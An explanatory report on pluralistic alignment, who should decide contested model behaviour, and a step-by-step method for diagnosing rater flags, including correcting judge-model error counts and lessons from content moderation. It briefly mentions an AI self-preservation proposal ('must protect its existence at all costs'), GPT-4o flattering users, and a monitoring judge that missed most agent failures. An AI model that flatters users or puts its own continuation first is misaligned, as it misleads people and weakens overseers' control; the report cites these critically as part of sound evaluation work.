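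Two paragraphs can also leave people out. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified six views on gun control among their participants. The term "Overton pluralism" comes from earlier work, which uses it for an answer containing every reasonable view. The 1,208 American participants wrote their opinions on some of 60 questions and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. A view counted as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

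The models covered only 35% to 41% of the views on average. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the figure to just 69%. These models are now old, but newer ones will still have part of the problem, because an answer that covers six views has to be longer or say less about each.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41). They compared only seven models, so the pattern could easily be chance. Coverage and neutrality are still worth measuring separately, because a bland answer can seem neutral while representing almost nobody's views.

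### Different answers for different users

A developer can give different groups different answers instead of choosing one answer for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that learns one policy for several overlapping groups. The policy changes its mix of answers according to which groups a user belongs to, but every mix must stay within a fixed distance of a reference mix.

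They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. They divided the satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix by the satisfaction it actually got, so a ratio of 1 means the group did as well as it would have with that mix. In the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. The method's limit is also purely statistical, so it wouldn't by itself stop the model from giving a dangerous dose. A chatbot would need separate rules that no setting can override.

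The method helps most when members of a group want the same thing. Country and demographics don't predict a rater's strictness well, so a developer would do better to let users choose a setting than to guess it. For example, operators can already turn on relationship personas for Claude.

Checking such settings requires results for each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall average of 50%.

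Another problem with adapting to users is that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. A setting that adjusts tone or caution is therefore easier to defend than one that hides opposing arguments.

Users can also switch to another company's model. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), models' survey answers matched those of demographic groups more closely when there were more providers, but some groups remained harder to serve. The test used existing models that were not competing for these users, so it shows only that more choice could help.

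### Who may decide

Developers have a good argument for making some decisions themselves. They answer for the harm their models cause, and they can see risks that a rater judging one reply can't. OpenAI, for example, considered the risk of mass political persuasion when it reviewed the public's proposals.

He et al. warn that open consultations lack good ways to tell trolling from an unpopular but sincere minority view. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, for example, someone proposed that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs". Open consultations also lack the elections, courts and public records that make lawmakers accountable.

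Critics reply that developers lack accountability too. Ali and colleagues cite the argument that AI safety has less legitimacy because people from a narrow range of backgrounds shape it. A company may also profit from the answer it calls safest or most helpful. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept rules they dislike if the process for choosing them was fair.

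Governments can also claim a say. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI. Such a requirement doesn't settle what a neutral answer to a question about abortion would contain, so someone still has to interpret it.

The developer's claim is strongest when a mistake could hurt people outside the conversation, or when the danger appears only at scale. It is weaker when an informed adult bears most of the risk, as in the painkiller case. A developer that overrules the public because of a hidden risk should describe that risk as fully as it safely can, so that people can tell a safety judgment from a commercial preference.

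### What to record

A record should let someone who disagrees see what was at stake and how to challenge the result. This constructed example settles the medical dispute:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | May the model tell adults whether they can combine over-the-counter painkillers? |
| Evidence of a value dispute | Raters kept their positions after seeing the full conversations, the rule's intended meaning and the overdose data. |
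| Options and best reasons | Refer everyone, to protect people who misjudge their health. Answer with a warning, because adults have a right to package information. |
| Decision and limits | Answer with a warning. Refer children and anyone who mentions a serious illness. |
| What it gives up | Some users won't mention an illness that matters. |
| Decision-maker and interests | The head of health policy decided. The company benefits when users get more answers. |
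| People consulted | 200 adults and ten pharmacists. The team reported each group's views separately and did not hold a binding vote. |
| Dissent | Three pharmacists wanted referral for everyone. |
| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if harm exceeds an agreed rate. |

The record should also include a few test questions with the replies the decision requires. The training team needs these because the old comparisons may still be in the reward model's data. If those comparisons favour referral, further training could slowly restore the policy the decision-maker rejected.

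## Sorting a batch of flags from start to finish

A team with 200 flags doesn't have time to run every test on every flag. Interviewing raters and consulting a rule's authors takes hours, and most flags don't need it. The team saves the most time by starting with quick tests that settle many cases. The order also affects accuracy, because some tests give misleading results if mistaken flags are still in the batch.

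### The order of the tests

Before the sorting starts, whoever prepares the items restores missing parts of conversations, merges duplicate flags and checks that the software displayed each reply correctly. Items that nobody can restore leave the batch as missing context. The rest go through these steps:

| Step | Test | The flag leaves if | Owner of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recheck | The rater states the rule and judges the item again. | The rater withdraws the flag. | Manager of the rating work |
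| 2. Compare with the rule | An auditor applies the justification test to the reply and to the one the rater wanted. | Only the rater's preferred reply passes. | Training team |
| 3a. Ask the authors (clear rules that raters reject) | The authors explain what they intended. | They didn't intend this result. | Editors of the specification |
| 3b. Clarify (rules that leave the case open) | The editors clarify the wording with the authors, and the raters judge again. | The raters now agree. | Editors of the specification |
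| 4. Decide | The decision-maker considers the objections that remain. | The decision is on record. | Named decision-maker |

A complaint leaves at the first step that settles it. If a flag contains two complaints, each goes through separately.

The team can also stop early for practical reasons. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for online safety workers, calls it a waste to analyse every possible cause when one is obvious and easy to verify. It also allows a team to drop a problem that is trivial or seems to have stopped, if investigating it would take too many resources.

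Starting with the test that takes less time per settled flag saves time. That figure is the test's time per flag divided by the share of flags it settles. If a recheck takes three minutes and settles 15% of flags, while a comparison with the rule takes 20 minutes and settles 35%, the recheck takes 20 minutes per settled flag and the comparison takes 57. If each test settles different flags, starting with the recheck takes 200 × 3 + 170 × 20 = 4,000 minutes for 200 flags. The reverse order takes 200 × 20 + 130 × 3 = 4,390 minutes, or six and a half hours more.

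Rechecking flags first also helps keep rater mistakes out of the later tests. If a rater skipped the paragraph that answered the question, an editor could rewrite a good rule to satisfy a complaint that the rater would have withdrawn on a second look.

Value disagreements come last because they are the flags that remain after the team has tested for model errors and flawed rules. A decision-maker who takes them earlier will spend time on disputes that the rule's authors could have settled in one sentence. The team may still need a temporary rule on the first day if the disputed replies could hurt someone.

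### A batch of 200 flags

In this constructed example, the team has already restored the missing context, and each flag contains one complaint.

| Test | Flags tested | Flags settled | Cause | Flags left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters recheck their verdicts | 200 | 30 | Rater error | 170 |
| An auditor compares replies with the rules | 170 | 70 | Model error | 100 |
| Authors review clear rules that raters reject | 35 | 15 | Specification error | 20 |
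| Editors clarify rules that left the case open | 65 | 45 | Specification error | 20 |
| Decision-maker considers what remains | 40 | 40 | Value disagreement | 0 |

The totals are 30 rater errors, 70 model errors, 60 specification errors and 40 value disagreements.

After the second test, 100 flags look like complaints about the rules. In 35 of them, the model followed a clear rule that the rater rejects. The rule writers say that the wording had an effect they didn't intend in 15 of these cases, and they stand by it in the other 20. The team should explain the writers' reasons to the raters behind those 20 before recording a value disagreement, because some raters may accept them.

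In the other 65 cases, the text could justify either reply. Clarifying it gets the raters to agree on 45, but they still disagree on 20. That success rate is plausible for a small project. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 in a random sample. Discussion settled 21 of these and improved the guidelines. A third person decided the other ten, which gave each post a label but didn't establish why the first two had disagreed.

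In some of the 45 clarified cases, the model's old reply breaks the clarified rule, so the training team also needs to correct the model. The specification error still caused the flag, since nobody could have called the reply wrong under the rule's old wording.

These shares aren't a reliable basis for another team's planning. In the Reddit audit, for example, only about a fifth of the disagreements with human labels were model errors.

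### Correcting the count of model errors

The auditor will make mistakes too. Suppose an earlier trial found that the auditor catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly reports 10% of other cases as breaches. If T is the number of real breaches among the 170 flags, the auditor should report

0.9T + 0.1(170 − T) = 70

which gives 0.8T = 53, so T is about 66. The auditor correctly reported about 60 of these and missed about seven. The other ten or so reported breaches are something else.

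The general formula works with shares of the batch:

real share = (reported share − false-report rate) / (catch rate − false-report rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for judge models. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set of cases for which people have already established the right answers.

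A small calibration set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 10% comes from five false reports in 50 cases, the true rate could be between about 4% and 21%. The number of real breaches could then be between about 50 and 73, even if the 90% figure is exact.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the auditor can barely tell breaches from other cases. With the rates above, each extra reported breach raises the estimate by 1.25. If the auditor caught 60% of breaches and wrongly reported 40% of other cases, each extra report would raise it by five, and the team would need a better auditor.

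A judge's error rates on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. A team should check whether they still hold after retraining, since the new model's mistakes may be subtler. The calibration cases should also be as hard as the flags, because an auditor who does well on obvious breaches could do much worse on complaints that raters have already confirmed.

### When one wrong turn costs more than another

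The corrected count doesn't identify which ten reports are false. Whether that matters depends on what happens to them next.

Suppose that retraining the model on a case that wasn't a breach costs 20 hours, mostly to find and undo the damage. Sending a real breach to the editors wastes only two hours, because they see that the rule is clear and pass the case on. If p is the chance that a reported breach is real, the expected costs are:

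- Send it to the training team: 20(1 − p)
- Send it to the editors: 2p

Training has the lower expected loss only if p is above 20/22, or about 91%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

About 60 of the 70 reported breaches are real, so p is 85%, which is below the threshold for acting on them. A second reader could raise p. Suppose this reader has the same error rates as the auditor, makes mistakes independently and takes 20 minutes per flag. They would confirm about 54 real breaches and one false one.

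| What the team does with the 70 reported breaches | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Send all of them to the training team | 208 hours |
| Send all of them to the editors | 119 hours |
| Have a second reader check them, then send confirmed breaches to the training team and the rest to the editors | 56 hours |

The saving depends on the second reader making different mistakes from the auditor. If it repeats half of the auditor's false reports, the last figure rises to about 139 hours, and the team would do better to send everything to the editors. Two copies of the same judge model are therefore a poor choice of readers.

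The threshold should be lower when a delay could be dangerous. If the model may be giving people harmful doses, waiting for the editors to review the rule could do far more damage than a bad round of training. If the team counts that delay as equivalent to 100 hours, the threshold falls to 20/120, or 17%. The team could then block the replies with a temporary instruction in the system prompt, which is easier to undo than training, and let the editors check the rule afterwards.

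### How far models can do the sorting

Sending only hard cases to people can save time, but only if something can tell which cases are hard. *Not Self-Decidable* tested models on a related task, deciding whether a condition in a rule needs judgment or whether fixed code could check it. For example, code can check "keep logs for 24 months", but "make an adequate disclosure" needs judgment.

Four models from three companies sorted 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on the obvious ones, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance. GPT-4o classified 41 of these as checkable by code, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

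Picking the most cautious model wouldn't solve this. GPT-4o wrongly assigned only 1% of the judgment conditions in the regulatory text to code, but 71% of those in the rules of a working credit agent. Code can't always check those rules, even though they look mechanical. One forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. The agent fills in the consent field itself, so code that reads the field would only confirm what the agent recorded.

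Requiring all four models to agree helped where their errors differed:

| Conditions | Correct when all four models chose "code can check this" |
|---|---|
| Invented rules with known answers | 99% |
| Regulatory text | 97% |
| The credit agent's rules | 83% |

On the credit agent's rules, the models made the same mistakes. Even the 83% overstates how well they did, because code could check 67% of those conditions anyway. The unanimous panel was also so cautious that, on regulatory text, it found only about a fifth of the conditions that code could check.

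With more detailed instructions, the models agreed more often, but their new agreements were often wrong. The share of AI Act conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across all the regulatory text, the newly unanimous answers were right 58% of the time, compared with 89% for answers on which the models had agreed without the extra detail. Answering "code" for every newly agreed condition would have been right 75% of the time.

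The study used older models, relied on another model for the regulatory text's reference answers, and included only 24 judgment conditions in the credit agent's rules. It also examined the choice between code and judgment, which is different from finding the cause of a flag. But the same risk applies here, since a panel could unanimously call a reply a model error because the rule sounds clear, and nobody would escalate the case. Sending a clear case to a person by mistake wastes a measurable amount of time, but this mistake is harder to notice because the case looks like any other finished one.

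Random checks are a partial remedy. If 17% of a panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, checking 20 of them at random will turn up at least one mistake about 98% of the time. If only 3% are wrong, the chance is 46%, so a panel that good needs a larger sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a working system in which a model must pass a test against expert labels before a team uses it, and people then check a random sample of its daily verdicts.

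TikTok's experience suggests that the savings vary a lot from rule to rule. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trained model labels videos and passes uncertain ones to a slower AI agent. The agent can look up earlier examples, read longer definitions and zoom in on part of a frame. On test sets with roughly equal numbers of violating and acceptable videos, the system labeled 96% of videos correctly for poor-quality content, 82% for sexually suggestive content and 78% for clickbait.

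Using models cut human work by 85% for misleading promotions but only 27% for sexually suggestive content, while matching the quality of human labelling. A team should therefore test automation for each rule before deciding where to use it.

An agent that resolves every uncertain case can also hide specification errors. One TikTok definition used "inverted V" for an area of exposed skin, and the model kept misjudging it. The original definition has 26 words, while the expanded one for such cases has nearly 1,000. If the agent keeps having to look up the long version of a rule, the editors should know.

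Models can already save time by finding the relevant rule, grouping similar flags and drafting the best case for each reply. They shouldn't close a case as a value disagreement, because that diagnosis depends on what the rule's writers meant and whether the rater still objects after hearing it, which the team can find out by asking them.

### What content moderators measure

Social media companies have sorted complaints like these for years, and parts of their practice are public. TSPA recommends defining the problem, gathering data, listing possible causes, confirming one and then checking that the fix worked. Its guide says large drops in quality are commonly caused by policies that don't fit their goals, reviewers who misapply the policies, or faulty systems. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation, gives people who check its examples a similar set of problems to report: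 a wrong label, a bad match with the policy, ambiguity or a technical fault.

Neither list has a separate place for someone who understands a policy but rejects its goal. *PolicyShiftGuard* tells its checkers to ignore their personal preferences. This is sensible for checking labels, but it means the form can't record a value disagreement.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) narrows down the cause by measuring how often labellers agree with one another and how often they match a set of expert labels. Low agreement suggests an ambiguous policy or poor training, while high agreement with many wrong answers suggests a shared misreading of the policy. Both measures are quick to calculate for a whole batch, but when agreement is low, someone still has to work out whether the wording or the training is at fault. The measures also can't reveal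 a policy that the experts apply correctly but its writers regret.

Published accuracy figures mostly measure enforcement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in 12 of the actions it measured was a mistake under the company's own policies. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people estimate precision by reviewing a sample again. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to break ties, and Meta acknowledges that these reviewers sometimes err.

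A flawed policy can pass this kind of review. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. A reviewer checking those posts against the old policy would have called the removals correct. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, challenged the policy itself in a separate review. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), Meta then allowed the word in posts that have no signs of violence and don't praise people it had designated as dangerous. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

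The Board's caseload also supports rechecking first. Of the 65 decisions it issued in 2024, 31 (nearly half) were "summary" decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that Meta changed its mind about these cases after the Board selected them. The Board picks a tiny fraction of more than half a million appeals, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

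Selection has an even larger effect on the figures from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes from users in the EU. It asks only whether a platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases it could review, and in 55% of those about content that Facebook had removed.

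This is consistent with Meta's 91%, because Meta samples from most of its enforcement actions, disputed or not, while the Appeals Centre sees only disputed ones. The Centre's reviewers may also read the same policies differently. A team will find the same gap between its flagged replies and a random sample of its model's replies.

Missing context was also a problem at the Appeals Centre, which found for the user by default in 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Those default decisions closed the cases without anyone learning whether the platform had made a mistake. A team that closes unreadable flags in the raters' favour would likewise not learn whether the raters were right.

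None of these figures measures how often anyone found the right cause. Meta's precision measures how often reviewers think an action fitted the policy, which is closest to the second step in the table. For the later steps, a team will have to get its own figures by having a second group diagnose some of the same flags.

Large platforms also limit who may take those later steps. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that companies mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, while policy teams can examine only a tiny fraction of decisions. That division keeps verdicts consistent, but it gives the people who see the most cases little chance to report that a rule is wrong. They can do so through the feedback form's question about whether the rule is right.

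### Signs of a failing process

| Sign | Possible fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One cause absorbs most flags. | Sorters choose the cause they know how to fix, or one question is too easy to answer "yes". | Have people from another team sort 30 of the flags again without seeing the first results. |
| The same flags return after a fix. | The diagnosis was wrong, there was a second cause, or old labels are still in the training data. | Compare the raters' new reasons with the old ones. |
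| Raters withdraw nearly every flag, or none. | They feel pressure to back down, or don't want to admit mistakes. | Ask for fresh verdicts in private. |
| No case ever reaches the decision-maker. | Editors are settling value disputes through the wording. | Review recent edits that changed verdicts. |
| The mix of causes changes suddenly, with no new model or rule. | Someone changed the software or the raters' training. | Run an old, already sorted batch again. |
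| A judge model finds almost no breaches. | The judge is missing them. | Have people read a random sample of replies that passed. |
| Diagnosed cases pile up. | The owner has no time or no duty to act. | Track how long each owner's cases have waited. |

None of these proves that the process has failed. After a bad model release, most flags may come from model errors, as they probably did when GPT-4o began flattering people. In that case, outsiders who sorted the flags again would get the same result.

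Returning flags are the most useful sign, because the team can use them to check the diagnosis against what happened next. The team should compare rates, such as flags per 10,000 replies, since the number of users may have changed. It should also check for outdated labels before concluding that the diagnosis was wrong. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a routine for updating labels in a system that moderates content by comparing it with past cases. When a policy changes, moderators search for similar cases and keywords, then correct the labels and reasons of every past case the change affects.

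Sudden changes often have mundane causes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a brief doubling of wrongful removals in late 2025 to a bug. In the same quarter, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, apparently because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. To catch technical faults like the bug, Tian and colleagues regularly run the same model on the same fixed set of items. If the scores move, the cause must be technical, since neither the content nor the model's instructions have changed.

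A low count from a judge model is especially easy to misread as success. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. A judge like that could report no breaches while the agents were committing many, and the correction formula doesn't help when the count is zero. People would discover the breaches only by reading some of the approved replies.

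Unfinished work is harder to notice when the diagnosis looks complete. Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions aren't binding, sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A team can avoid this by agreeing in advance that each owner must either make the fix by a certain date or send the case back with a reason.
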